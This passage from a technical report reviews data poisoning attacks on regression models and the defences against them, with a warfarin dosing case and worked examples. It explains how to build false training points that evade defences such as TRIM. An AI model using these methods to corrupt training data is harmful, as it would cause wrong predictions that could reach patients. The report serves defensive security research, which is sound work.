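| House prices | OptP | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| House prices | StatP | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Most transferred attacks did about as much damage as the originals, but OptP against ridge on house prices lost more than half its effect. Jagielski and colleagues do not identify the cause. Several transferred attacks did more damage than the originals, up to 78% more. An attacker who knew the real training data could have inserted the same points, so either the original search fell well short of the best attack or averages over five runs vary a lot. The substitute sets apparently came from the same three collections as the real ones. An attacker who has to gather records from another hospital or another city's housing market might do worse.

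### The warfarin study

It is hard to tell from an MSE what happens to a patient, so Jagielski and colleagues expressed the results for the health data as doses of warfarin. Too much of the drug causes bleeding and too little allows clots. Their data set covers 5,700 patients, and the model predicts a weekly dose from demographic details, genetic variants and other medicines. They trained it with OptP's false points at a 20% poisoning rate and compared each patient's predicted dose with the original one.

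| Share of patients | Change in dose under LASSO, at least | Change in dose under ridge, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 37% | 32% |
| Three in four | 93% | 88% |
| Half | 139% | 151% |
| One in four | 224% | 274% |
| One in ten | 359% | 460% |

Jagielski and colleagues give these figures as quantiles in their table, but in the text they describe 93% as the average change for three quarters of the patients. It is the smallest change among those patients, so the description understates the harm. The percentages don't show whether doses rose or fell, but at least half the patients had changes of more than 100%, so their predicted doses must have more than doubled or become negative. At an 8% poisoning rate, half the patients still had their doses changed by 75% or more.

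This was a simulation on stored records, so no patient took a dose based on a poisoned model's output. A doctor would probably notice a prescription several times the usual size, and patients on warfarin have regular blood tests. Smaller errors might cause more harm in practice because they are easier to miss.

The attacks also assume generous access to the training data. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that 59 contributors supplied the warfarin data, an average of 1.7% each. A 20% poisoning rate therefore equals the share of about twelve average contributors, while one dishonest contributor might control about 2%.

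The attacks may also create false records that would not fit in a database that stores a patient's genetic variant in a single field. The warfarin data have 67 features, some of them categorical, such as a genetic variant. The model uses a separate column for each category, with a 1 for the patient's category and a 0 for the others, which brings the total to 167 columns. The gradient attack can set each column to any number between 0 and 1, so it can produce a patient with 0.4 in one variant's column and 0.7 in another's. StatP rounds to whole numbers, but nothing in its description stops it from assigning two variants to the same patient.

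*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025), by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, removes this weakness. Its attack makes a yes-or-no decision for each category and requires every false record to follow the same coding as a genuine one. This makes the optimisation harder, because a gradient cannot move a point smoothly from one category to another. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues combine the victim's training and the attacker's choice into one problem with both continuous and whole-number variables, and believe theirs is the first such model of a poisoning attack with categorical features.

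### A different measure of damage

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) kept the gradient method but changed what the attacker maximises. Jagielski and colleagues' attack maximises the error on clean data. Wen and colleagues' attack, Nopt, maximises the error on the whole training set, including the false points, relative to the error on the original set. It aims to scatter the training data as widely as possible around the fitted line.

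At a 20% poisoning rate, Nopt produced a higher MSE than the 2018 attack on all four datasets (house prices, loans, warfarin doses and bike rentals) with all four regression methods (ordinary least squares, ridge, LASSO and the elastic net). The gap was narrow for ridge on warfarin doses, where the MSE was 0.145 with Nopt and 0.134 with the 2018 attack. It was widest on bike rentals, where the MSEs for ridge were 0.15 and 0.036.

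These figures do not show that Nopt harms predictions more. Wen and colleagues describe the outcome as the final model's MSE on the training data, which includes the false points. That is the quantity Nopt maximises, and a false point far from the line increases it even if the line hardly moves. For one false point and ordinary least squares, the formula from the previous section makes the difference exact. If $r$ is the point's residual against the clean model and $h$ its leverage, the sum of squared errors rises by

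$$\underbrace{\frac{r^2h}{(1+h)^2}}_{\text{clean points}}+\underbrace{\frac{r^2}{(1+h)^2}}_{\text{false point}}=\frac{r^2}{1+h}$$

In the eight-point example, placing the false point at $(1,\,0)$ raises the total by 0.512, of which the false point itself contributes 0.410. Between two points with the same residual, Nopt's objective favors the one with less leverage, because the fit shifts less toward it. An attacker who wants to spoil predictions on clean data would usually prefer more leverage, at least up to $h=1$.

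The numbers also need care because a later table in the same paper presents the least-squares, ridge and LASSO results as LASSO results at rates of 4%, 12% and 20%, so one of the two tables must be wrong. Newer work again targets the error on genuine data. According to *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), Suvak and colleagues (2026) choose the features of the false points to maximise a linear regression's MSE on the true training data, and their attacks beat an earlier benchmark algorithm.

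### Attacks on non-linear regressors

The attacks so far were designed for linear models. Müller and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to test poisoning on non-linear regressors. They explain that the gradient method does not carry over to large neural networks because solving its equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, and even small, widely used networks have a few million. The method also assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, which is generally infeasible for a neural network.

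StatP does not need gradients, so Müller and colleagues tried it on three non-linear models: a neural network, kernel ridge regression and a support vector regressor. It had little effect. With 10% poison, the neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Their explanation is that real records rarely lie in the corners where StatP puts its false points, so a flexible model can fit the false points there and still fit the real data elsewhere, while a linear model has to compromise between them.

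Their own attack, called Flip, puts the false points where the real data are. The attacker needs a sample of similar records and the range of plausible responses. Flip selects the records in the sample with responses closest to either end of the range, since these can move the furthest. It keeps their features and moves each response to the opposite end. For example, it copies the record of a patient who needs a very low dose, keeping the same age, genes and medicines but changing the dose to the highest allowed. The training data then contain contradictory examples in the same region, and the model cannot fit both.

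Flip is a fully black-box attack, because the attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm and never queries the model. Müller and colleagues tested it on 26 data sets with seven regressors, the three non-linear ones and four linear ones. They set aside a quarter of each data set as the attacker's sample and added false points to the victim's training data at levels of 2% to 10%. These percentages appear to be poisoning ratios, which are almost the same as rates when they are this small. After each attack, they retuned every model's settings on the poisoned data, as a victim unaware of the attack would.

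With 4% poison, the MSE of most regressors doubled on average, and it kept rising roughly in proportion to the amount of poison. Flip did more damage than StatP on average across the seven models. Müller and colleagues did not compare Flip with OptP, so their results don't show how much damage an attacker on a linear model gives up by not using gradients. They also report a clean MSE of about 0.003 for most regressors, which is hard to reconcile with the much higher 0.051 they give for the neural network in the StatP test.

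The attack on the warfarin data used 2% false points, about the share an average contributor supplied. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error, and the fall in the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one.

| Model | Error on clean data | Error with 2% poison | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% |
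| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% |
| Support vector regressor | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | None (a rise of 1%) |

These changes are much smaller than those in Jagielski and colleagues' warfarin study, but the attacker here has a tenth as much poisoned data and knows nothing about the model. The smaller changes are probably the better guide to what a single dishonest contributor could do. Kernel ridge, a non-linear model, was affected about as much as the linear ones, so its flexibility did not protect it once the false points had the same features as real patients.

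The support vector regressor and Huber regression were more robust across the 26 data sets. Both use a loss that grows linearly, not quadratically, with large residuals, so a false response at the far end of the range has much less influence on the fit. On the warfarin data, though, only Huber regression was almost unaffected.

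## Defences that discard badly fitting points

Huber regression, which withstood Müller and colleagues' attack on the warfarin data, keeps badly fitting points but limits their influence on the model. Other defences remove such points from the training set. To do so, the victim has to measure how badly each point fits a model, and the only model available may be one that the false points have already distorted.

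### Huber, RANSAC and RONI

Huber regression penalises small residuals by their square, as least squares does, but its penalty grows only linearly beyond a threshold. A point past the threshold therefore pulls on the line with the same force however large its residual is. In the eight-point example with two false points at $(1,\,0)$, Huber regression with a threshold of 0.1 predicts 0.75 at $x=1$, while least squares predicts 0.533.

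Huber's loss limits the influence of a point's residual but not of its features, so a point with high leverage can still largely determine the fit. Even if the loss is the absolute residual, which Huber's loss approaches as the threshold shrinks, a single false point at $(10,\,0)$ pulls the best line through itself and changes the slope from 0.6 to −0.02. A range check would exclude $x=10$, but not unusual combinations of permitted values. Huber regression also fails at feature values where false points outnumber clean ones. Adding five false points at $(1,\,0)$ to the four clean ones at $(1,\,0.8)$ lowers the prediction at $x=1$ to 0.08.

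RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a random sample of the data and counts how many points lie within a threshold distance of it. It repeats this with new samples and keeps the model with the highest count. This works well if some samples contain no poison. Jagielski and colleagues tested RANSAC against their attacks using samples of at least 25 points. At a 20% poisoning rate, only about one in 265 random samples of 25 points is free of poison. RANSAC therefore mostly compares models fitted partly to poison, and one of those may have a higher count than a clean model does.

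Rejection on negative impact (RONI) comes from research on spam filters. It trains the model with and without each point, and removes any point that clearly worsens the results on a small validation set. An attacker could damage a spam filter with one email containing every word in the dictionary, and RONI could detect such an email. In regression, the damage usually comes from many points that each have a small effect. Suppose the example had 800 clean points, half at each location, and 200 false points at $(1,\,0)$. Removing one false point would raise the prediction at $x=1$ from 0.5333 to 0.5342.

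RONI's validation set also has to come from the same suspect data. If it has the same mix of clean and false points as the training set, the poisoned line already fits the validation set best. Removing a false point then slightly raises the measured error, which favours keeping the point.

Jagielski and colleagues attribute these failures to their false points being inliers, meaning points that resemble the clean data. That description does not fit StatP well, because StatP puts its points in corners where few real records lie. A more important reason is probably that a large enough group of false points pulls the model toward itself, so those points no longer fit badly. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, add that with many features, ordinary noise can hide outliers from these classical methods.

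### TRIM

The defence that Jagielski and colleagues designed, TRIM, searches for the $n$ training points that a single model can fit best, where $n$ is the number of clean points. If $D\cup D_p$ is the poisoned training set of $N=n+p$ points and $I$ a selection from it, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\;\mathcal{L}(I,\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |I|=n$$

Trying every selection is impossible. For a training set of 467 clean and 117 false points, about the size in their experiments at a 20% rate, the number of possible selections has more than 120 digits. But each half of the problem is easy if the other half is solved. Anyone who knew the right model could pick out the points that fit it, and anyone who knew the right points could fit the model. TRIM alternates between the two:

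1. Choose $n$ of the $N$ points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all $N$ points, including those left out.
3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model to those points.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops falling.

A point that TRIM leaves out in one round can return in the next. The loss never rises, because step 3 selects the points with the lowest loss under the current model and step 4 fits the best model to those points. Since the number of possible selections is finite, the procedure must stop. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most.

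Jagielski and colleagues tested the defences against OptP, their strongest gradient attack. The comparison below uses the published ratios for ridge regression on house prices.

| Defence | MSE as a multiple of the clean model's |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Huber regression | 198 |
| RONI | 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | At most 1.01 |

Huber regression's error was more than three times that of the undefended model, and RONI's was 18% higher. TRIM's MSE was within 1% of the clean model's for ridge and LASSO on all three data sets, except for LASSO on house prices, where it was 6.4% lower, possibly because TRIM discarded genuine outliers along with the poison. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.9 for Huber regression and 15.7 for RONI.

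A method by Chen, Caramanis and Mannor did worst. In one case its MSE was 63,087 times that of the undefended model. The method comes with a proof, but the proof assumes uncorrelated features with equal variance, and real records do not meet this condition.

Huber regression did poorly on house prices but well in Müller and colleagues' warfarin test, and the two results are compatible. In the warfarin test, the attacker added only 2% false records and copied their features from real patients, so these records had little extra leverage. The house model has many features and few training records, which makes high-leverage combinations of features possible. Also, the only Huber setting that Jagielski and colleagues mention tuning is the threshold, so the Huber model may have had a weaker penalty than the ridge model it was compared with.

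TRIM had two advantages in this comparison. First, Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of false points, which a real victim would not know. Their version of RANSAC also used this number, but Huber regression and RONI did not. Second, OptP maximises the damage to a model without a defence. Its false points tend to have responses at the limits of the range, far from the clean line, so TRIM finds them easily. An attacker who expected TRIM would choose other points.

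### What TRIM's theorem guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that holds for any false points whatever. Let $a=p/n$ be the poisoning ratio, which must be less than 1, $\theta_0$ the model fitted to the clean data $D$, and $\hat\theta$ the best possible solution of the selection problem. Then there is a set $D'$ of $(1-a)\,n$ clean points for which

$$\mathrm{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-a}\;\mathcal{L}(D,\theta_0)$$

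The proof starts with the clean data, which are one possible selection of $n$ points. The best selection therefore has a loss no greater than $\mathcal{L}(D,\theta_0)$. At most $p=an$ of the selected points are false, so at least $(1-a)\,n$ are clean. The squared residuals of those clean points add up to at most the total for the whole selection. Dividing that total by $(1-a)\,n$ instead of $n$ gives the factor $1/(1-a)$.

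Jagielski and colleagues give this factor as 1.25 for 20% poison because they use 20% as the ratio of poisoned to clean points. A poisoning rate of 20% is a ratio of 0.25, which gives a factor of 1.33. The factor grows without limit as the poisoning rate approaches 50%. For ridge, LASSO and the elastic net, the loss on the right-hand side of the bound also includes the penalty, which loosens the bound further.

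The theorem applies to the best possible selection, which TRIM may not find. TRIM stops when neither half-step improves the loss, and this can happen at a selection far from the best one. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that TRIM does well in practice.

The bound also covers only part of the clean data. At a 20% poisoning rate, a quarter of the clean points can lie outside $D'$, and the theorem puts no limit on the errors there. These are likely to be the clean points that the model predicts badly, because the points in $D'$ were selected for small residuals. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on $D'$ should be close to the error on all the clean data because both come from the same distribution, but that may not hold when the subset wasn't chosen at random.

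TRIM can go wrong in the eight-point example. Suppose that the attacker adds five false points at $(1,\,0)$ and that TRIM starts from the fit to all 13 points instead of from a random selection. That line predicts 0.2 at $x=0$ and 0.356 at $x=1$, where it is slightly closer to the false points than to the clean ones.

| Points | Size of residual at the start | Points that TRIM keeps | Size of residual at the end |
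|---|---|---|---|
| Four clean at (0, 0.2) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Five false at (1, 0) | 0.36 | 4 | 0 |
| Four clean at (1, 0.8) | 0.44 | 0 | 0.80 |

TRIM keeps the eight points with the smallest residuals, which include four of the false points and none of the clean ones at $x=1$. The refitted line passes exactly through all eight, so TRIM stops and returns a slope of −0.2 instead of 0.6. The MSE on the clean points is 0.32, compared with 0.099 without any defence.

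The theorem still holds. The ratio is 5/8, so $D'$ needs only three clean points, and any three at $x=0$ have an error of zero. TRIM also found an optimal solution. The true line and the false one each fit eight points perfectly, so they tie for the best possible selection, and a more thorough search would not break the tie. With real data the attacker would be in a stronger position, because genuine responses scatter around the true line, while the attacker can put the false ones exactly on another line.

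The poisoning rate in this example is 38%, far higher than most research considers, but the same failure can occur at much lower rates because it depends on which records are in the majority at $x=1$, not in the whole dataset. Suppose that $x=1$ marks a rare genetic variant, and the data contain 96 clean records at $(0,\,0.2)$, four clean records at $(1,\,0.8)$ and five false records at $(1,\,0)$. The false records are less than 5% of the data. Starting from the fit to all 105 records, TRIM again drops the four genuine carriers of the variant and returns a slope of −0.2. Most random starts lead to the same result, since they usually leave the false records in the majority at $x=1$. The theorem's factor is only 1.05 and the MSE over all the clean records is only 0.026, but the prediction for every carrier is wrong by 0.8.

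### Guessing how much poison there is

TRIM needs $n$ as an input, so the defender must estimate how many points are false. Müller and colleagues tested how much a wrong estimate matters. They used Flip to add 4% false points to the warfarin, loan and house data, then ran TRIM with assumed levels from 0 to 10%. The test error was lowest when the assumed level was correct. Guessing too low left false points in the training set, and guessing too high removed genuine records, including some that the model needed.

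Ordinary cross-validation can't be used to choose the guess, just as it can't for the penalty strength, because the held-out data also contains poison. Müller and colleagues therefore use the training loss. Their defence, Iterative Trim or iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses at the share of poisoned points. While false points remain in the training set, each increase removes some of them and the loss drops sharply. Once they are gone, further increases remove only genuine records, and the loss barely changes. iTrim chooses the first guess at which the loss drops by less than a threshold from the previous guess. On the warfarin data with 4% poison, the loss fell by several orders of magnitude by the time the guess reached 4%, then levelled off.

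The user must set a maximum guess and the threshold. Müller and colleagues used a maximum of 14%, six evenly spaced guesses and a threshold of 0.001, on data scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their rule picks the guess one step past the point where the curve levels off. It would therefore discard some genuine records even if nobody had attacked the data, though the results suggest that this does little harm.

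Müller and colleagues compared iTrim with TRIM on the 26 data sets and seven models of their Flip experiments, with up to 10% poison. They had TRIM assume 14% throughout, to imitate a cautious victim. Both defences reduced the damage, and iTrim had the lower median error over the seven models at every level of poison. Its advantage was greatest when there was little poison, because TRIM then discarded many genuine records. One run of iTrim took about 1.6 minutes on average. They chose iTrim's threshold using the same 26 data sets, so the comparison may favour iTrim slightly, although thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well.

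On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim removed nearly all the harm. It brought the mean absolute errors of the linear models and kernel ridge back to within 1% of their clean values. The neural network performed 2% better than its clean version. The support vector regressor did worst, with an error 3% above the clean level and 2.9% fewer patients receiving an acceptable dose.

These results depend on the attack. Flip moves each response as far as it can, so every false point adds a lot to the training loss, and removing it lowers the loss noticeably. In these tests, one step of iTrim's search covers about 2.8% of the data. If the false points in that step had residuals smaller than about 0.19, removing them would lower the MSE by less than 0.001, and the rule would treat the data as clean. An attacker could therefore keep the residuals small and accept less damage per point. The next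 section covers such attacks, including 2026 tests of TRIM and Proda.

Proda, the defence that Wen and colleagues proposed, replaces TRIM's single starting point with a very large number of small random groups. For each group of $g$ points, it fits a line, finds the $n$ training points closest to that line and fits a second line to those. It then keeps the set of $n$ points with the lowest MSE. If the poisoning rate is $\pi$, a group contains no poison with probability $(1-\pi)^g$. To make the chance of missing every clean group less than one in 100,000, Proda needs

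$$k=\frac{\ln 0.00001}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-\pi)^g\big)}$$

groups. A group must have at least one more point than the model has features, because fewer points do not determine a line. Wen and colleagues found that results became stable only when $g$ was near the square of the number of features.

| Points per group | Groups needed at a 20% rate | Time at 1,000 groups a second |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38 | 0.04 seconds |
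| 28 | 5,946 | 6 seconds |
| 50 | 806,646 | 13 minutes |
| 60 | 7.5 million | 2 hours |
| 276 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ years |

The last row is the minimum for a model that uses all 275 features of the house data. Citing computational limits, Wen and colleagues tested Proda on only the first three to eight features of each data set. The times in the table use their conversion, which is based on an assumed processing speed, not a measured one.

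Wen and colleagues present speed as Proda's main advantage, because in the worst case TRIM might have to try every selection of $n$ points. That worst case is an upper limit from the proof that TRIM stops, and they do not show a data set on which TRIM comes near it. In their own comparison, TRIM took 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda with groups of 50 took 13 minutes at a 20% rate. Proda was less accurate than TRIM on most data sets when the groups were small, and about equally accurate when they were large.

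Like TRIM, Proda needs the poisoning rate as an input. Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20% when the rate is unknown, and they tested this with LASSO and groups of 70 points against their own attack, Nopt. The table gives the MSE when the true rate was 20%.

| Data set | Clean model | No defence | Proda, assuming 10% | Proda, assuming 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
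| Loans | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.140 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| Bike rentals | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.068 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

When Proda's assumed poisoning rate was too low, the defence removed only part of the damage. When the rate was high enough, the MSE fell suspiciously far below that of the clean model. An MSE of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ is no larger than a computer's rounding error, and no model predicts bike rentals on new days that accurately. The figures appear to measure the error on the points that Proda kept, and discarding more points nearly always lowers that error. This would also explain why overestimating the rate looks harmless in Wen and colleagues' tests but raised the error in Müller and colleagues' tests, which measured it on separate data.

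A low error on the kept points does not show that the defence worked. In the example with five false points, the line with a slope of −0.2 fits every kept point perfectly. Proda would make the same mistake, because it ranks selections by the same measure as TRIM and only searches more of them.

### Comparing points with their neighbours

A defence can also look for false points by their position among the other training points instead of their residuals. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues do this with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. On a flat sheet of evenly spread points, doubling the distance takes in four times as many neighbours, and the LID is 2. In a solid block, doubling the distance takes in eight times as many, and the LID is 3. They estimate it from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to a point's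 $k$ nearest neighbours in a sample of the data, the largest being $r_{\max}$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

A point with neighbours at distances of 5, 7, 9 and 10 has an estimated LID of about 3.5. An isolated point with neighbours at 9.7, 9.8, 9.9 and 10 has an estimate of about 66, because its neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. The defence divides the average LID of a point's neighbours by the point's own LID. This ratio is near 1 for ordinary points, but would be about 0.05 for the isolated point if its neighbours had LIDs of about 3.5.

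The defence then gives each point a weight between 0 and 1 according to this ratio and fits the model by weighted least squares. Suspicious points stay in the data but have less influence on the fit. One version sets the weights using the known distributions of the ratio for clean and false points. A victim would not have these distributions, so this version serves only as a baseline. The practical version does not require knowing those distributions or the number of false points.

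Weerasinghe and colleagues report that their defence lowers MSE by up to 76% compared with undefended ridge regression, and that it is more accurate and faster than earlier defences. This best case is measured against the poisoned model, not the clean one. If an attack had multiplied the error by ten, a 76% reduction would still leave it at 2.4 times the clean level.

They say the defence makes no assumptions about the attacker, but their reasoning depends on the attacker moving false points away from the normal distribution of features. Flip keeps the features of real records, so its false points would not look unusual if distances were measured on features alone. False points that form their own dense cluster might also pass, because their nearest neighbours would be each other. Genuine patients with rare characteristics may look isolated and lose influence on the model that sets their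 dose.

Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues developed a version for non-linear regression in *Closing the BIG-LID* (2021). They first adapted the gradient attack to non-linear models by passing the features through fixed non-linear functions before a ridge regression. Their attacker is white-box, starts from copies of genuine records and can change each value only by a limited amount, so that the false points stay near real ones. They found that far less than the usual 20% poison could do considerable damage to non-linear models.

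The BIG-LID defence first calculates how much a small change in each training point would alter the model's error on a validation set, and selects the most influential points for closer inspection. False points should be overrepresented among them, since the attacker chose them for their effect on the model. Without this selection, false points are a small minority whose LID values are hard to separate from those of clean points. BIG-LID then uses LID and a probability model to estimate which of the selected points are false, reduces their weights, refits the model and repeats the process.

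In the work on BIG-LID, influence alone was not enough to separate false points from clean ones, because a genuine record can also have a large effect on the model. (SEVER, a method with theoretical guarantees that appears later, also scores points by their gradients.) BIG-LID can be used without knowing the number of false points, and it works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted data, including support vector regression and neural networks. It does require a validation set, and if that set contains poison, the influence scores may identify the wrong records, much as can happen with RONI.

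Weerasinghe and colleagues report that BIG-LID outperformed several recent defences. They also tested it against an attacker who knew about the defence and could therefore move false points in directions that hardly change their LID, but the attack failed. The original tests of TRIM, iTrim and Proda did not include an attacker who adapted to the defence, so their reported gains are weaker evidence of how they would perform against one.

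## Regression attacks that stay close to the clean data

To get past defences like TRIM, an attacker can put the false points close to the clean ones, but then needs more of them to do the same damage. In the eight-point example, one false point at $(1,\,0)$ lowers the prediction at $x=1$ from 0.8 to 0.64. With a false response of 0.4, the attacker needs three points for the same effect, and with 0.6, sixteen. No number of points at 0.6 can push the prediction below 0.6.

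Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that adding extra points may take a real attacker very little effort. Much industrial training data comes from sensors and other connected devices, and a few suppliers make most of them, so one security flaw can expose many devices at once. Detection is a bigger problem for the attacker, because a victim who notices the attack may throw away the entire training set.

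Their attacker knows the training data, the features and the model, but not which defence the victim uses. They call this limited knowledge. Under this report's definitions, it is a white-box attack on an undefended model. They then test the attack against defended models.

### Weighing damage against detection

The attacker maximises a weighted sum of two terms:

$$\max_{D_p}\;\;\alpha\,\frac{W(\theta^*)}{W_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,\frac{R(D_p)}{R_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

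Here $W$ is the poisoned model's MSE on clean validation data, $R$ is the risk of detection, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the effectiveness weight. At a weight of 1, the attacker ignores detection. At 0.3, the attacker gives up some damage to blend in, and at 0.1, stealth matters most. The weight only sets the relative priority of damage and stealth, so 0.3 does not mean that the attack does 30% of the possible damage.

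Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define the risk using two copies of the line fitted to the clean data, one shifted up and the other down by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the clean residuals. The risk is the false points' MSE around the upper line times their MSE around the lower one. For a single point with residual $r$ against the clean line, the risk is $(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$. This is zero at a distance of $\sigma$ from the clean line and slightly higher on the line itself, and it rises steeply beyond $\sigma$. For a batch of points, the risk is zero only if they all lie on the same side of the clean line, at a distance of $\sigma$.

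A simpler measure of risk would be $r^2$, the squared distance from the clean line. But the damage from one point also grows roughly as $r^2$, so the weighted sum would be a multiple of $r^2$, and the best position would be either on the line or at the limit of the allowed range. The more complicated risk allows positions in between. If the normalised damage is about $a\,r^2$ and the normalised risk is $b\,(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$, the best residual satisfies

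$$r^2=\sigma^2+\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{a}{2b}$$

As the effectiveness weight rises, the false point moves smoothly outward from $\sigma$ until it reaches the limit of the range.

The same formula shows why the two terms need normalising. If $b$ is thousands of times larger than $a$, the point stays close to $\sigma$ for almost every weight below 1. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw this in a synthetic example, where the false points without normalisation were outliers at a weight of 1 but sat among the clean data at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. They therefore divide the risk by the largest value that any batch of false points reaches when the weight is 1, and divide the damage by the model's MSE just before the current batch. With both corrections, the points moved inward gradually as the weight fell.

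The attack then follows a gradient, as OptP does, but computes it by running 30 to 100 steps of the victim's training and tracing back through them to find how the result depended on each false point. This avoids the large matrix inversion and the assumption that training has reached an exact optimum, so the method also works on neural networks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe they are the first to study optimised poisoning of neural networks in regression. Their networks are small, with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units.

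### Tests on four data sets

| Data set | Training records | Features | Trusted records given to DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interest rates | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear regression on all four data sets and neural networks on the first two. They replaced clean records with false ones in steps of about 7.5 percentage points, up to a poisoning rate of 45%, and averaged each result over ten random splits of the data. The linear models had no penalty on their weights because cross-validation on clean data had chosen a negligible one. Without a defence, the error grew with the effectiveness weight, and the attacks harmed the neural networks more than the linear models.

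They measure a defence by its defence gain, the percentage by which it lowers the test error of the poisoned model:

$$\text{defence gain}=100\times\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{no defence}}-\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{defence}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{no defence}}}$$

A gain of 50% means the defence halved the error, and a gain of −100% means it doubled the error. Gain is measured relative to the poisoned model, so a gain near zero may mean the attack did little harm.

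TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER (which screens points by their gradients) gave linear models little protection from the stealthy attacks. At a weight of 0.1, most defences had a negative gain, meaning the victim would have done better to train on the poisoned data without them. Even at a weight of 1, the kind of attack they were designed for, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, such as below 15%, and did harm above that. Huber regression did badly at every weight on all the data sets except appliance energy. Most defences also performed poorly on neural networks, and their gains on the loan data were generally lower than for linear regression.

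TRIM, SEVER and some other older defences take the share of points to discard as an input, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it to 40% at every poisoning rate. At a rate of 7.5%, such a defence discards at least 32 genuine records in every hundred. Müller and colleagues had already found that TRIM's error rises when this share is set too high. Some of the negative gains at low rates may therefore be due more to this setting than to the attack.

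### How TRIM can make a model worse

The fixed 40% does not fully explain TRIM's failures, because TRIM also failed in a synthetic example where it was given the exact number of false points. The clean data had one feature, spread evenly between −5 and 5, and responses scattered around the line $y=0.8x$ with a standard deviation of 1.2. TRIM found the false points at a 20% poisoning rate but began to miss some at about 24%. In another run, which limited how extreme the false points could be, TRIM rejected several clean points and no false ones, and its fitted line was further from the true line than the one fitted without a defense.

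Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that enough false points pull the model so far toward themselves that it fits them as well as it fits the clean points. Carnerero Cano's doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (2024), which also contains the stealthy attack, defines this threshold as the model's "poisonability", the number of false points at which clean and false points have the same average error.

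The one-point formula can be extended to estimate this threshold. Put $k$ false points at the same place, each with leverage $h$ and residual $r$ against the clean fit, among $n$ clean points. The two groups have equal mean squared errors when

$$r^2\left(1-\frac{k^2h}{n}\right)=\sigma^2\,(1+kh)^2$$

At the edge of the range in the synthetic example, $h$ is about $4/n$. False points there blend in if they lie within $2.3\,\sigma$ of the clean line at a 20% poisoning rate, within $2.9\,\sigma$ at 24%, and within $5.3\,\sigma$ at 30%. Above one third, they blend in at any distance. TRIM compares individual points rather than averages, so these figures show only roughly where it starts to miss false points.

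In the stealthiest version of the attack, the false records all lie exactly $\sigma$ above the true line, where the attacker's risk is zero. Suppose that 30% of a large data set is false, that the false records have the same spread of features as the genuine ones, and that the clean residuals follow a normal distribution. The fitted line moves up by $0.30\,\sigma$, which leaves the false records only $0.70\,\sigma$ away from it. Many genuine records lie further away than that, mostly below the line. TRIM discards those, so the line rises and the false records fit even better in the next round. The results below are calculated for this case, with errors measured on clean data (BayesClean is the new defence described next).

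| Defence | Height of the fitted line above the true one | MSE | Defence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.30\,\sigma$ | $1.09\,\sigma^2$ | – |
| TRIM, told the correct share (30%) | $0.72\,\sigma$ | $1.52\,\sigma^2$ | −40% |
| TRIM, told 40% | $0.84\,\sigma$ | $1.71\,\sigma^2$ | −57% |
| BayesClean | $0.28\,\sigma$ | $1.08\,\sigma^2$ | +1% |

TRIM keeps every false record in both cases. Without a defence, the attack raises the error by only 9%, so most of the harm comes from TRIM.

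### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed BayesClean to work without an estimate of the poisoning rate and without trusted data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. If $\mu(x)$ is the prediction for a training record, its variance is

$$v(x)=s^2+x^\top S\,x$$

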